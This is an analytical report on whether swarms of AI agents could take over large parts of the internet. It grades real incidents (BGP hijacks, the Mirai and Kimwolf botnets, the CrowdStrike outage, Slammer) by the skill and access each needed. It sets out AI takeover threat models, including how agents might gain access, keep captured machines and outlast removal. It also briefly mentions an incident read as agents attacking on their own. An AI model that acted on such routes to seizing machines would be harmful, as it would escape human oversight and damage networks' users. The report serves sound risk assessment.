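Researchers at Calif built a worm with help from AI models. According to Sabin, it could hijack accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, read private messages and spread to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. WeChat's users have many different phones and internet providers, but that variety can fail to protect them because they all depend on WeChat. However, people directed this work, so it isn't evidence that a swarm could do the same alone.

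The faulty update that Ortutay recalled best illustrates how far one supplier's fault can spread. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to the security software that it runs on customers' Windows machines, and a fault in the update made machines crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the update was part of its regular operations and was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024) states that the update was released at 04:09 UTC and corrected 78 minutes later, at 05:27, and that the outage was not the result of a cyberattack.

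Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's bad update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the broad economic and social effects to CrowdStrike's popularity with organisations that run critical services. The update affected more than five times as many machines as the Emotet botnet, which, according to MalwareTech, had infected 1.6 million systems when police took it down in 2021. Many customers recovered within hours, but CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that it took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows installations to be back online.

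None of the grades of extent used here fits the outage, because nobody seized anything, which is a good reason to judge damage separately from control. The outage would seem minor if judged by the number of machines affected, since they were such a small share of the world's computers, but the damage depended heavily on which computers they were.

The outage is weaker evidence of what a swarm could do. CrowdStrike's customers had already given it permission to change software on their machines. An attacker would have to gain that access first, and Madduluri's remarks to Sabin do not explain how agents would get it. A crash is also very different from lasting control, because the victims notice immediately and start repairs.

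Even with those limits, the middle view is easier to defend than Amodei's forecast, because far fewer things would have to go wrong. The internet's old weaknesses also matter less in this view, because a major supplier's update system may be modern and well maintained.

### Questions that divide the three views

Amodei's supporters, the sceptics and those who hold the middle view disagree mainly about four things:

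1. How much skill does a large seizure take? Supporters need the answer to be "not much", at least for neglected devices. Hutchins largely agrees that simple automation is enough, but he concludes that attackers gain little by adding AI. Dhamani's objection implies that the work grows with every new kind of system. For Madduluri, the skill that matters is whatever it takes to get into a major supplier.

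2. What can agents do without people? Amodei sees the Hugging Face incident as a sign that agents will attack together on their own initiative, while Guerrero-Saade and Misra blame the way OpenAI trained and contained them. The middle view can accept either account, since a swarm under human direction could also do great damage.

3. Can captured machines keep an AI running? Tait and Thickstun think not, if the AI is one of the best models, and Lee expects computing costs to hold any swarm back. Zhou and Freeman think that small models may soon manage it on household devices. Madduluri and Nelson don't need captured machines to run anything, because a swarm on rented hardware might do its harm before anyone cut it off.

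4. Could defenders remove it? Anthropic advises people to prepare for self-replicating AI that is "here to stay", but Martin sees no explanation of how a botnet would outlast the police. On the middle view, removal might come too late to prevent the worst of the damage. CrowdStrike corrected its update in 78 minutes, and some of its customers were still recovering a week later.

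## How much skill BGP hijacks have needed

False routes have been diverting internet traffic for almost 30 years, and some of the worst were accidents, which suggests that a BGP hijack doesn't take much technical skill. But a hijacker does need a position in the routing system from which other networks will accept an announcement, and hijackers have gained that position in very different ways.

### Why a false route can win

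A false route usually wins because routers prefer the more specific address block. In *War Story*, the internet engineer Job Snijders compares this to entering a street and city into a car's navigation system instead of the city alone. The more detailed instruction is usually better, and the internet would not work without this rule.

When a false route and a true one cover address blocks of the same size, routers often choose the one with the shorter path, so the hijacker attracts only some of the traffic. But every router that accepts a false route for a smaller block will use it over the true one, even if the router is close to the real owner.

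All this depends on other networks accepting the false route. If the hijacker's own provider filters it out, it goes no further.

### The accidents of 1997 and 2008

At 11:30 a.m. on 25 April 1997, a router at the American provider MAI Network Services received about 23,000 routes from a customer. The router split them into smaller blocks and erased their paths, which made MAI look like the origin of a large part of the internet. In *7007 Explanation and Apology*, Vincent Bono (1997) admitted that his company had failed to filter the customer's routes. Sprint, then one of the large providers, accepted the routes from MAI and spread them. Engineers still call the incident AS 7007, after MAI's network number.

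MAI cut its routing connection to Sprint within 15 minutes and had unplugged all its equipment by 12:15, but Sprint's routers kept spreading the false routes. Some providers lost contact with nearly all the main US networks for up to three hours, according to a report quoted in RISKS Digest (1997), a forum on computer failures. Network World's *An Internet logic brownout* (1997) put the recovery time at about an hour in most places and seven and a half hours in the worst. The magazine concluded that the incident was a real problem but not a catastrophic collapse. Bono wrote, "I'm not sure that I could duplicate the event if I tried."

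The AS 7007 incident probably came closer to taking over the whole internet than any later case, although the internet was tiny then. Madory lists similar accidents at Turkish, Chinese and Malaysian operators in 2004, 2010 and 2015, each lasting less than an hour. In 2023 he wrote that there had been no large accident of this kind for many years, which he credits to better filtering.

In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered operators to block YouTube over a video it considered anti-Islamic. Pakistan Telecom did so with a false route that should have stayed inside its own network, but by mistake also sent it to PCCW Global, a provider that connected it to the rest of the world. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, an analysis by the European address registry, gives the times on 24 February (in UTC):

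- **18:47:** Pakistan Telecom announces a block of 256 addresses that includes YouTube's website. Within two minutes the false route has spread as far as it ever will.
- **20:07:** YouTube announces the same block. Some networks return to the true route, but others still find Pakistan's path shorter.
- **20:18:** YouTube announces the two halves of the block separately. They win wherever networks accept them, but few networks accept such small blocks.
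- **21:01:** PCCW withdraws the false routes and the hijack ends.

YouTube took 80 minutes to respond, and its countermeasures only partly worked. The provider that had let out the false route ended the hijack.

### The MyEtherWallet theft

On 24 April 2018, thieves used a hijack to rob customers of MyEtherWallet, a website for managing the cryptocurrency ether. They diverted traffic meant for Amazon's domain name service, which looks up the numerical address for a website's name. For about two hours, some people who typed the correct name reached a copy of the site on a Russian server.

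The false routes came from eNet, a provider in Ohio. CyberScoop's *Internet infrastructure server hijacked for $152,000 Ether theft* quotes Amazon as saying that a malicious actor had compromised a provider. Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* (2018), written the same day, raised the possibility that one of eNet's customers had announced the routes instead.

The hijack reached only part of the internet. Cloudflare's directory service gave wrong answers in 11 cities, including Chicago, Sydney and Djibouti, and worked normally everywhere else. Three of eNet's other large providers did not seem to have accepted the routes. Browsers also warned visitors that the copied site could not prove its identity, so the thieves could rob only those who clicked past the warning.

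The thieves stole 215 ether, worth about $152,000. Madory puts the theft at $17 million, but CyberScoop reports that the thieves' accounts held millions of dollars' worth of ether before the attack, so his figure may include that money.

By 2022 thieves had found a way around the browser warning. In an attack on users of the Korean exchange KLAYswap, they tricked a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites' identities, into issuing them a valid certificate. They stole about $2 million in several hours. Madory stresses that the victims had been following best security practice.

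### What RPKI checks and what it misses

RPKI lets the holder of an address block publish a signed record of which network may announce the block and how small the announced pieces may be. Other networks can check the routes they receive against these records. A route is valid if it matches a record, and invalid if records exist for its addresses but none match. If there is no record for the addresses, the check has no result and networks normally accept the route.

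Protection therefore requires address holders to sign records and other networks to reject routes that conflict with those records.

Signing is now common. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reported that on 1 May 2024, a majority of routes in the internet's older address format had signed records for the first time. In early 2026, Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update* reported that 60.3% of those routes were valid, 37.7% were unsigned and 2.0% were invalid. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cited a 26 July count by the network operator Hurricane Electric, which found records for about 67% of all announced blocks across both formats. Coverage in China, long the largest gap, rose from 4% to 81% in a few months of 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*.

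Rejection is harder to measure than signing, because signed records are public but filtering happens inside each network. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that operators in Indonesia had signed for 90.6% of addresses in the older format by late 2025, but that the figure for rejecting invalid routes was only a little over 22%. Operators put off rejection because they fear dropping legitimate traffic, and some have old systems that make rejection difficult.

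A few large carriers pass routes on to most of the world, so the national figures matter less than they might seem to. Snijders names AT&T, Comcast, NTT, Cogent, Arelion and Lumen among those that reject invalid routes. Sparkle, another global carrier, joined them in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reported that by early 2024 an invalid route already spread at most half as far as it otherwise would.

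But the check covers only the network named as the route's origin. A route can pass if a hijacker forges the path so that the real owner still appears at the end of it. The check also doesn't catch genuine routes that a network passes on when it shouldn't. In November 2018 the Nigerian operator MainOne mistakenly passed on other networks' routes, all with correct origins, and a good deal of traffic for large internet companies went through China as a result.

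A newer kind of record, Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA), helps networks check a route's path. A network signs a list of the providers that carry its traffic, and other networks can then reject a route that supposedly reached them through a provider not on the list. The number of networks with such a record rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). Ipregistry cites a count of 2.54% of networks by July 2026. The records only provide protection when other networks check routes against them.

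### Why few people noticed the Fastly hijack

In 2024 a state-run operator in a large country hijacked some addresses belonging to Fastly, which delivers content for many websites, to disrupt traffic. Technically this was much the same as the YouTube incident of 2008, but hardly anyone noticed. Snijders explains that Fastly had signed records for all its addresses, so the big carriers automatically rejected the false routes. The only measurable effect was on traffic to the hijacker's own network.

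His article first appeared on Fastly's blog, and he has worked on RPKI for years, so he had reasons to tell it as a success story. Still, Fastly could hardly have hidden an outage like YouTube's. A comparison in Bargisen's *The Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents* is consistent with his account. An operator in Myanmar hijacked a block of Twitter's addresses in 2021, and a Russian operator hijacked the same block in 2022. The second false route spread less far, which Bargisen attributes to a signed record.

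These operators only wanted to block a website, so they did not try to disguise the false origin. The Fastly case is good evidence that RPKI stops undisguised hijacks, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a hijacker who tried to evade it.

### Orange Spain's stolen password

In January 2024 an attacker used RPKI against Orange Spain, whose network it was supposed to protect. Malware had stolen an employee's password in September 2023, according to researchers quoted in Dark Reading's *Administrator account for Middle East internet registry hacked*. The password gave access to the company's account at RIPE NCC, where Orange could sign records for its addresses. The password later appeared in a public collection of stolen credentials, and the attacker claimed that the account had no two-factor authentication.

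On 3 January the attacker signed false records that named another network as the rightful origin of Orange's addresses. Networks that reject invalid routes then began to reject Orange's real ones. Orange's routes in circulation fell from about 9,200 to 7,400, and its traffic was sharply down from about 14:20 to 18:00 UTC, when its engineers regained the account and signed correct records. *Signed but not secure* (benjojo, 2024) reports that most of Orange's estimated nine million or more customers lost access to many websites. Orange finished cleaning up the records on 8 January.

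The attacker had started changing records at 09:28, almost five hours before the main outage. Those changes were public and did little harm at first, so somebody watching them would have had time to stop the attack.

Other organisations had weak protection like Orange's. RIPE NCC (2024) found exposed passwords for 870 accounts, 104 of them linked to the accounts that members use to manage their addresses. The registry had already reset about half of the passwords. It has since made two-factor authentication mandatory, which makes a similar attack considerably harder.

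### The forged documents of July 2025

The July 2025 hijack began when an attacker impersonated a small Indonesian internet provider, using forged documents and a domain name similar to the real company's. The attacker persuaded a multinational provider to connect them under the Indonesian company's network number. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes the case, which APNIC investigated with LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean.

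The attacker diverted some of LACNIC's own addresses three times, for about 20 minutes on 9 July, 15 minutes on 10 July and five minutes on 12 July. LACNIC found out because a user's emails weren't arriving. The problem looked like a routine fault and it was late in the evening, so the staff planned to deal with it the next day. Investigators at first suspected the Indonesian company and later apologised to it.

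APNIC believes the attacker was testing how far suspicious routes would spread. Its account is inconsistent about how far they did, reporting in one place that the false routes reached only a small part of the internet and in another that they spread widely because too few networks reject invalid routes. Either way, RPKI did not stop them. The multinational provider closed the connection after the real holder of the network number reported the fraud, according to APNIC's *RPKI vs Social Engineering Attack*.

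APNIC thinks ASPA would have made the attack far harder. It also wants providers to call a company's registered contacts before connecting a new customer who claims to represent it, and to stop relying on letters of authorisation, which are easy to forge.

### Longer hijacks in 2026

The cases up to 2025 suggest that hijacks end quickly. Several from 2026 make that less certain.

On 28 August a hijacker diverted traffic for 256 addresses used by Softaculous, which makes software for web-hosting companies. The hijacker also obtained a valid certificate, as the KLAYswap thieves had done, and used the diversion to deliver a malicious update for Virtualizor, a Softaculous product that manages virtual servers. The update reached a handful of servers. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), the company's own account, describes two waves of diversion over about 33 hours, with an 11-hour lull between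 them. At the peak, about 72% of the 368 points from which RIPE NCC monitors routing were sending this traffic toward the hijacker.

The addresses belonged to Hetzner, a German hosting company. Hetzner took almost 12 hours to announce the small block itself, and the diversion stopped within minutes. But Hetzner withdrew its announcement that afternoon, and the hijack resumed in the evening. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, found that the false route had counted as valid under RPKI. He thinks stricter records would have greatly reduced its spread and could have prevented the fraudulent certificate. He traces the route to NexonHost, a relatively unknown hosting provider. He suspects that somebody had broken into NexonHost or that a customer had taken advantage of its weak security.

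BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes a campaign against China's three big carriers that lasted from June to October. It began with false origins for 13 small blocks, none of which had a signed record. The median announcement lasted five and a half minutes. From 19 July the hijackers instead forged paths, which origin checks could not detect, and on one day they affected 1,294 blocks. Chinese operators had been signing records in large numbers since April, which may or may not be why the hijackers changed their method. BGPKIT, which makes tools for analysing routing data, at first looked only for false origins, so it concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July and missed the next three months.

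In November somebody hijacked the connections between Bitcoin miners and the services that coordinate their work. According to Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT*, each episode lasted between a minute and a half and three hours, and on 20 November single episodes hit between 1,050 and 1,600 mining sites. The miners were using an unencrypted protocol from 2012, and a hijacker had exploited the same weakness by 2014. Braiins runs such a service and advertises its secure connections, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The profits were small. EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) reported that the diverted rewards came to less than $17,000.

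The clearest exception to hijacks ending quickly was still going on in December. Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT* describes a network that took a name similar to that of the Japanese carrier NTT. Since early November, it has been announcing roughly 150,000 of other organizations' addresses, including two large blocks held by Siemens. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other abuse, notified Siemens and two providers on 12 November, but none had replied by 4 December. The real holders were not using the addresses, so no customers lost service and complained.

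### Grading the cases

| Case | Skill | Privileged position | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 7007, 1997 | None, an accident | Provider connected to Sprint | Diversion of much of the internet's traffic, mostly for about an hour |
| YouTube, 2008 | Low | National operator | Diversion of one company's traffic for two and a quarter hours |
| MyEtherWallet, 2018 | Medium | Provider, probably compromised or misused by a customer | Diversion in some regions for about two hours |
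| Orange Spain, 2024 | Low | Stolen registry account | Outage of under four hours, with no traffic gained |
| Fastly, 2024 | Low | State-run operator | Negligible outside the hijacker's network |
| LACNIC, 2025 | Medium | Provider deceived with forged documents | Three diversions of 5 to 20 minutes |
| Softaculous, 2026 | Medium | Hosting provider, compromised or misused by a customer | Diversion in two waves over 33 hours, and a handful of servers captured |
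| Chinese carriers, 2026 | Medium | Two networks with willing or careless providers | Repeated diversions over four months |
| Unused addresses, 2026 | Low | Network with a misleading name | About 150,000 addresses, some for only hours, over several weeks |

Some of these grades are debatable. The MyEtherWallet theft counts as medium because the thieves needed a convincing copy of a website and control of a directory service as well as a false route; the hijack alone might not. The 2025 attacker's main skill was deception, which fits poorly on a scale designed for technical work. The Spamhaus case has lasted long enough for a partial seizure, but that grade means control of machines, and announcing unused addresses does not capture any.

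### Were hijacks easy, visible and short?

None of these cases needed high skill. The three low-skill ones aimed at companies' live traffic mostly required misusing an ordinary operator's tool. The deliberate thefts took more work, but the thieves adapted known techniques. Researchers have sometimes published techniques well before attackers used them. In 2008, researchers outlined how a hijacker could secretly intercept traffic and send it on to its destination, and the first documented case came to light in 2013, according to Madory.

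Each of these hijacks required a privileged position, but that position was often poorly guarded. An attacker can choose from tens of thousands of networks, so they don't have to deceive or break into a well-guarded one. A holder who misuses a position can also easily lose it. The provider in the 2025 case closed the connection, and in 2018 operators acted together to remove a network so notorious that engineers called it the "BGP hijack factory". Madory warns that such collective action is very unusual.

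A false route has to spread to work, and public archives record many of the routes that spread, so investigators have been able to reconstruct several of these hijacks almost minute by minute. Hijacks are harder to notice while they are happening. Orange overlooked hours of suspicious changes, LACNIC's staff mistook a hijack for an email fault, and BGPKIT missed three months of a hijacking campaign while it was looking for one.

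Most of the famous hijacks ended within hours, but not all hijacks do. An Italian police unit had a spyware company hijack addresses for six days in 2013. A routing error that sent some of Verizon's Asian traffic through mainland China lasted more than two years. The duration seems to depend mostly on whether anyone notices that traffic is missing. Millions of people noticed when YouTube disappeared, but a hijack or routing error can go unnoticed for a long time if the traffic still arrives or nobody uses the addresses. A hijack large enough to count as a takeover would be closer to YouTube's case, because it would disrupt networks all over the world and give their operators a strong reason to filter it.

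### What AI agents would change

AI agents would make the least difference to the technical part of a hijack, because it was seldom the obstacle. An agent as skilled as an average network engineer could do most of what these hijackers did if it had the same network access.

Agents could help attackers get that position. Agents have already used stolen and exposed credentials on real networks, and Orange's attacker needed little else. They would probably also make deception easier, so providers with weak identity checks would face more attempts. The defences that RIPE NCC and APNIC recommend would still help, since a second login check or a phone call to the real company works the same way whether a person or an agent made the request.

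Many simultaneous hijacks are a more serious concern, because they could overwhelm people who struggle to deal with one. Ending a hijack still often depends on one company reaching another, and in the Spamhaus case no reply had come after three weeks. But each hijack would need a connection to a network that will pass on false routes, and AI agents cannot create those connections by making more copies of themselves.

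False routes would be just as public if AI agents announced them, and a provider could still disconnect the customer responsible. A hijack by itself would also not give the agents computers to run on. The Softaculous hijacker used diverted traffic to take control of other people's machines, but captured only a handful of servers in 33 hours.

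## How much skill default-password botnets have needed

Anyone with an internet connection can try factory passwords on strangers' devices, such as cameras, without the privileged network position that a BGP hijack requires. People have built very large botnets this way since at least 2012.

The best-documented case of a default-password botnet is Mirai, the worm that infected cameras and home routers in 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked it for seven months.

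### How researchers counted Mirai's devices

An infected device looked for new victims by contacting random internet addresses, many of which were unused. A quirk in Mirai's code left a mark on each attempt. The researchers monitored 4.7 million unused addresses and found the mark 116.2 billion times. Other traffic would have matched it by chance only about 86 times.

The attempts came from 55.4 million different addresses, nearly a hundred times the number of devices Mirai ever had. Home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, so a single camera can be counted many times. The researchers therefore counted only the devices searching at the start of each hour. Address counts are still misleading. SecurityWeek reported that Kimwolf, a botnet that appeared in 2025, was using about 12 million addresses a week, although the security company Synthient estimated that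 it had just over 2 million devices.

The team used scans of the whole internet, in which devices often reveal their make, to learn what Mirai had captured. They could identify the device in just under a third of the responses, and most of those were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. They also set up decoys that looked like vulnerable devices and kept copies of whatever attackers installed on them. Akamai, one of the companies involved, ran a program that imitated a captured device and recorded the commands it received, logging 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets in five months.

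### From one machine to 600,000 devices

On 1 August 2016 a single machine at a US hosting company searched the internet for about two hours. Mirai began to spread about 40 minutes later. In the first minute 834 devices joined the search, and within ten minutes Mirai had infected 11,000. After 20 hours it had infected about 65,000.

Mirai spread to new devices automatically. An infected camera tried factory user names and passwords from a list of 62 pairs on other devices and reported any that worked to a server. Another program then installed Mirai on the new device.

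The total levelled off in September at 200,000 to 300,000. It reached about 600,000 at the end of November and then fell to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017.

That peak came partly from a software flaw in home routers. On 26 November the researchers began to see a version of Mirai that exploited the flaw, which exposed hundreds of thousands of devices that the password list had missed. The attack knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline in Germany. The company soon repaired its customers' routers, and the botnet lost the devices it had gained. The September figure is therefore a better measure of what factory passwords could achieve in 2016.

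Antonakakis and colleagues describe a botnet older than Mirai, Carna, as the first to capture household devices through default credentials, and put its size at 420,000 devices. Carna's operator used it to scan the entire internet and published the results as *Internet Census 2012*, which gave manufacturers about four years' warning before Mirai.

### Who built Mirai, and what they knew

Paras Jha and Josiah White ran ProTraf Solutions, a company that sold operators of Minecraft game servers protection from floods of junk traffic. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, describes in *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) how they attacked servers and then offered to stop the attacks. Dalton Norman joined them to help build and run the Mirai botnet. All three later pleaded guilty to computer crimes.

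Mirai's makers had experience both in flooding servers with traffic and in defending them, and could write their own malware. An older family of malware, BASHLITE, already used the same method of breaking into devices, guessing from six user names and 14 passwords. Mirai had a longer list, with entries for particular routers and cameras, and searched for victims much faster. Its makers also kept the program simple enough to run on many kinds of device.

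Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the internet's best-defended targets. "Novice" describes the techniques better than the people behind them, because a beginner could have guessed the passwords but probably could not have written a program that did so on hundreds of thousands of machines at once.

In September 2016 one of Mirai's makers published its source code, so a beginner no longer had to write the program. Researchers later found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that many different people were running Mirai botnets. Some of them worked hard to improve the program but gained little. One group kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th of the 33 in activity, as measured at a large US internet provider. The most active group, which carried out the best-known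 attack, ran a program that showed no sign of improvement. Once the code was public, extra skill seems to have made little difference to how many devices an operator could capture.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Mirai's code is still in use. Aisuru, which appeared in 2024, descends from it, and Kimwolf began as a variant of Aisuru. In August 2026, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reported another botnet built on Mirai.

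Estimates of the size of Aisuru and Kimwolf vary widely. In October 2025 KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, put Aisuru at about 300,000 devices. That autumn, Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) put it at about 500,000 and reported that it had doubled in four weeks, but Cloudflare has also published an estimate of one to four million. Synthient put Kimwolf at just over two million devices, and XLab, another research group, found 1.8 million. US prosecutors say only that it infected more than one million, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives a total of more than three million for Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, whose command servers police seized in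 March 2026. If that total is right, Aisuru must have had far fewer than four million devices at the time.

Default passwords matter less to these botnets than they did to Mirai. Nokia, which makes network equipment and sells protection against floods, compared their methods in Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* (2026):

- JackSkid tries common factory passwords, much as Mirai did.
- Aisuru exploits known software flaws in routers and video recorders. KrebsOnSecurity adds that some of its devices were still on their factory settings.
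- Kimwolf and Mossad enter through a maintenance feature that manufacturers left open on cheap Android TV boxes and similar devices.

Censys puts more emphasis on factory passwords for Kimwolf. But in January KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported Synthient's finding that two-thirds of Kimwolf's devices were Android TV boxes with no security or authentication built in, so most of its devices had no password to guess. These boxes were even less secure than the cameras of 2016 but harder to reach, because a home router normally shields them from the internet. Kimwolf got past the router through a flaw in the software that turns home devices into residential proxies. Some owners had unknowingly installed that software with a free app. Others had bought a TV box that came with it, according to Nokia's *One year later* (2026).

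That method was new, and finding it took more insight than trying factory passwords, although Nokia calls the flaw "trivial". Nokia counts more than two dozen other groups that now use the method. The people behind Kimwolf may have been very young. In May KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported the arrest of a 23-year-old Canadian whom prosecutors accuse of running the botnet, and in March KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. Neither report describes a conviction, and youth is a poor measure of skill. The suspects' ages do suggest, though, that building one of the biggest botnets ever recorded did not take a large organisation or a long career.

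Cloudflare mentions allegations that Aisuru's operators also used a more ambitious method, tampering with a manufacturer's software updates. Nokia (2026) describes what may be the same case, in which attackers used the update server of the router maker Totolink to capture more than 100,000 routers in one operation. This is closer to the supplier attacks that Madduluri worries about than to Mirai.

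Attack traffic from these botnets has grown much faster than the number of devices in them. In September 2016 Mirai hit Krebs's website with 623 gigabits per second, then one of the largest attacks on record. In October 2025 Aisuru hit a single Microsoft customer in Australia with 15.72 terabits per second, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Mitigates the Largest Cloud DDoS Attack Ever Recorded* (2025). A month later an attack attributed to Aisuru and Kimwolf reached 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the 2016 figure, according to The Hacker News (2026). Kimwolf had perhaps three times as many devices as Mirai at its peak. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from faster home connections. Nokia found that the average bandwidth of captured devices in North America rose by 75% in a single year, to 482 megabits per second.

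### Why growth levels off

Mirai initially doubled in size about every 75 minutes. It took almost four months to grow from 65,000 devices to 600,000, which would have taken about four hours at the initial rate. It reached 600,000 only because somebody added a new way to break into devices.

The main reason is that the supply of weak devices is finite. A worm that contacts random addresses finds easy victims quickly at first, but then more and more of its attempts reach devices it has already captured or cannot enter. The AI replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe would face the same limit.

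Botnets also lose devices. Restarting an infected camera removed Mirai, but the camera still had its factory password, so Mirai could capture it again. A botnet stops growing when it loses devices as fast as it captures them. Some newer botnets are harder to clear. Evooo1Bot, for instance, turns devices into persistent proxies.

Internet providers can remove many devices from a botnet at once, because infections tend to cluster in certain networks. Ten autonomous systems held 44% of Mirai's devices in September 2016. Infections at the worst affected, Telefónica Colombia, had fallen by 98.5% by the following February, which led Antonakakis and colleagues to suspect that the company had intervened.

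Botnet operators also compete with one another. Mirai shut down competing malicious software on the devices it captured, and its operators attacked one another's command servers. Competition has become fiercer since Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 botnets that target the same devices. Nokia reports that a typical attack used to involve hundreds of thousands of devices and now involves 20,000 to 30,000. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second.

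But rivalry limits the size of each botnet more than it limits the total number of captured devices. Nokia estimates that the number of devices attacking on a given day, across all botnets, rose from about one million to between eight and nine million over the year to June 2026. When US authorities broke up a large botnet in August 2025, other botnets took over its devices within days, according to Nokia's *DDoS in 2025*. A swarm of AI agents would therefore have to take many of its devices from criminals who already control them, and then keep those criminals out.

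The supply of weak devices can also grow. Censys found in July 2026 that more than 500,000 machines were still running Boa, web-server software that its developers abandoned in 2005. Chip makers include it in the software they give to device manufacturers, who may not know it is there, and owners usually cannot remove it. A newly discovered way to break in can enlarge the supply much more suddenly. Nokia estimates that the botnets of 2016 to 2024 peaked at around one million active devices, but that the weaknesses Kimwolf used have exposed 100 to 200 million devices.

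### What share of the world's devices is that?

Nokia estimated that about 100 million home devices, or 4% of the world total, were compromised, according to ITPro's *Critical networks face unprecedented threat as DDoS attacks are getting shorter*. That implies about 2.5 billion home devices worldwide. A reliable count of all connected devices is hard to find.

Mirai's peak of 600,000 devices would be about one in 4,200 of the world's home devices today. Kimwolf, which Nokia calls the largest botnet in history, had just over two million devices by Synthient's estimate, or about one in 1,250. Both shares would be smaller if the total included devices outside homes. Mirai's share was larger in 2016, when there were fewer devices. A botnet would have to be about 600 times the size of Kimwolf to control half the world's home devices.

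These shares show how far even the largest botnets have been from a takeover, but much less about the harm they can do. In October 2016 a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that supplied the numerical addresses of its customers' websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Dyn recorded about 107,000 attacking addresses, equal to 0.004% of today's home devices. The attacker was probably aiming at gaming services such as PlayStation, which used Dyn, and disrupted the other sites by accident.

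The record flood of November 2025 was far larger but did far less damage. It lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically. Cloudflare (2026) says it has 500 terabits per second of capacity, about 16 times the size of that attack. Most websites have nothing comparable. Cloudflare considers a flood of 100 megabits per second enough to overwhelm a server or website, and a single modern home connection can exceed that.

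Nokia's figure of 100 million compromised devices supports Amodei's side better than the size of any one botnet does. A single botnet of all these devices would be about 50 times the size of Kimwolf. But Nokia has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, and many of the devices only relay traffic for proxy companies. They also belong to many different groups, and no group has come close to controlling them all.

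### Grading the botnets

| Botnet | Main way in | Skill | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carna, 2012 | Factory passwords | Medium | About 420,000 devices |
| Mirai before publication, 2016 | Factory passwords | Medium | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| Mirai after publication, 2016–17 | Factory passwords, later also a router flaw | Low for those who reused the code, medium for those who added to it | Peak of about 600,000, then 100,000 |
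| Aisuru, from 2024 | Known software flaws and some factory settings | Medium, or high if its operators tampered with updates | 300,000 to 4 million, depending on the estimate |
| Kimwolf, 2025–26 | Devices without a password, reached through proxy software | High for the first operator, medium for imitators | 1 to 2 million |
| JackSkid, 2026 | Factory passwords | Low to medium | Part of a four-botnet total of over 3 million |

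The original Mirai counts as medium skill because its tool automated a method that BASHLITE already used. That grade is arguable, since Mirai's makers did build a new tool. All six cases are partial seizures, and none required a privileged position, unless access to a manufacturer's update server counts as one.

None of these accounts describes an AI agent spreading the botnet, so the autonomy scale does not apply. Nokia found a trace of Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, in one 2026 malware sample. A programmer who uses such an editor still directs the work, so this would be assisted operation at most. In 2016 the botnet spread fully automatically, running on devices whose processors were far too weak for an AI model of any size.

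This history largely supports the view that people of modest skill have captured large numbers of machines, especially once somebody else had published a tool. AI agents could add little to the capture of devices that still have factory passwords, because an ordinary worm already does that quickly and with few resources. They could make more difference by finding new flaws. Mirai's second surge came from a router flaw, and Kimwolf's growth came from a flaw in proxy software. An agent that could find such flaws regularly might keep a botnet growing past the point where earlier ones levelled off, at least until rivals copied the method or manufacturers fixed the flaws.

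## How much skill compromises of outdated systems have needed

Attackers rarely have to find a new flaw in software, because other people have already found thousands and published the details. When a flaw is discovered, the software's maker usually releases a patch, an update that fixes it. Attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong, and somebody often publishes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anyone able to adapt the exploit can then break into machines that lack the patch.

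Some machines lack a patch because their owners haven't installed it, and others because the manufacturer no longer supports them. A flaw that attackers use before a patch exists is called a zero-day.

### Slammer and a six-month-old patch

In July 2002 David Litchfield, a security researcher, discovered a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Six months later, on 25 January 2003, somebody released the Slammer worm, which infected machines that still lacked the patch. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The paper treats this as a minimum because errors in the worm's code kept some infected machines from ever contacting the addresses the researchers were monitoring.

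Litchfield's discovery took far more skill than writing the worm did. Much of Slammer's code came from an already published exploit, and the rest was not very complicated. The whole program was 376 bytes, about as long as three or four English sentences. Moore and colleagues judged its unknown author a decent but unremarkable programmer who made three small mistakes in the code that chose which addresses to attack.

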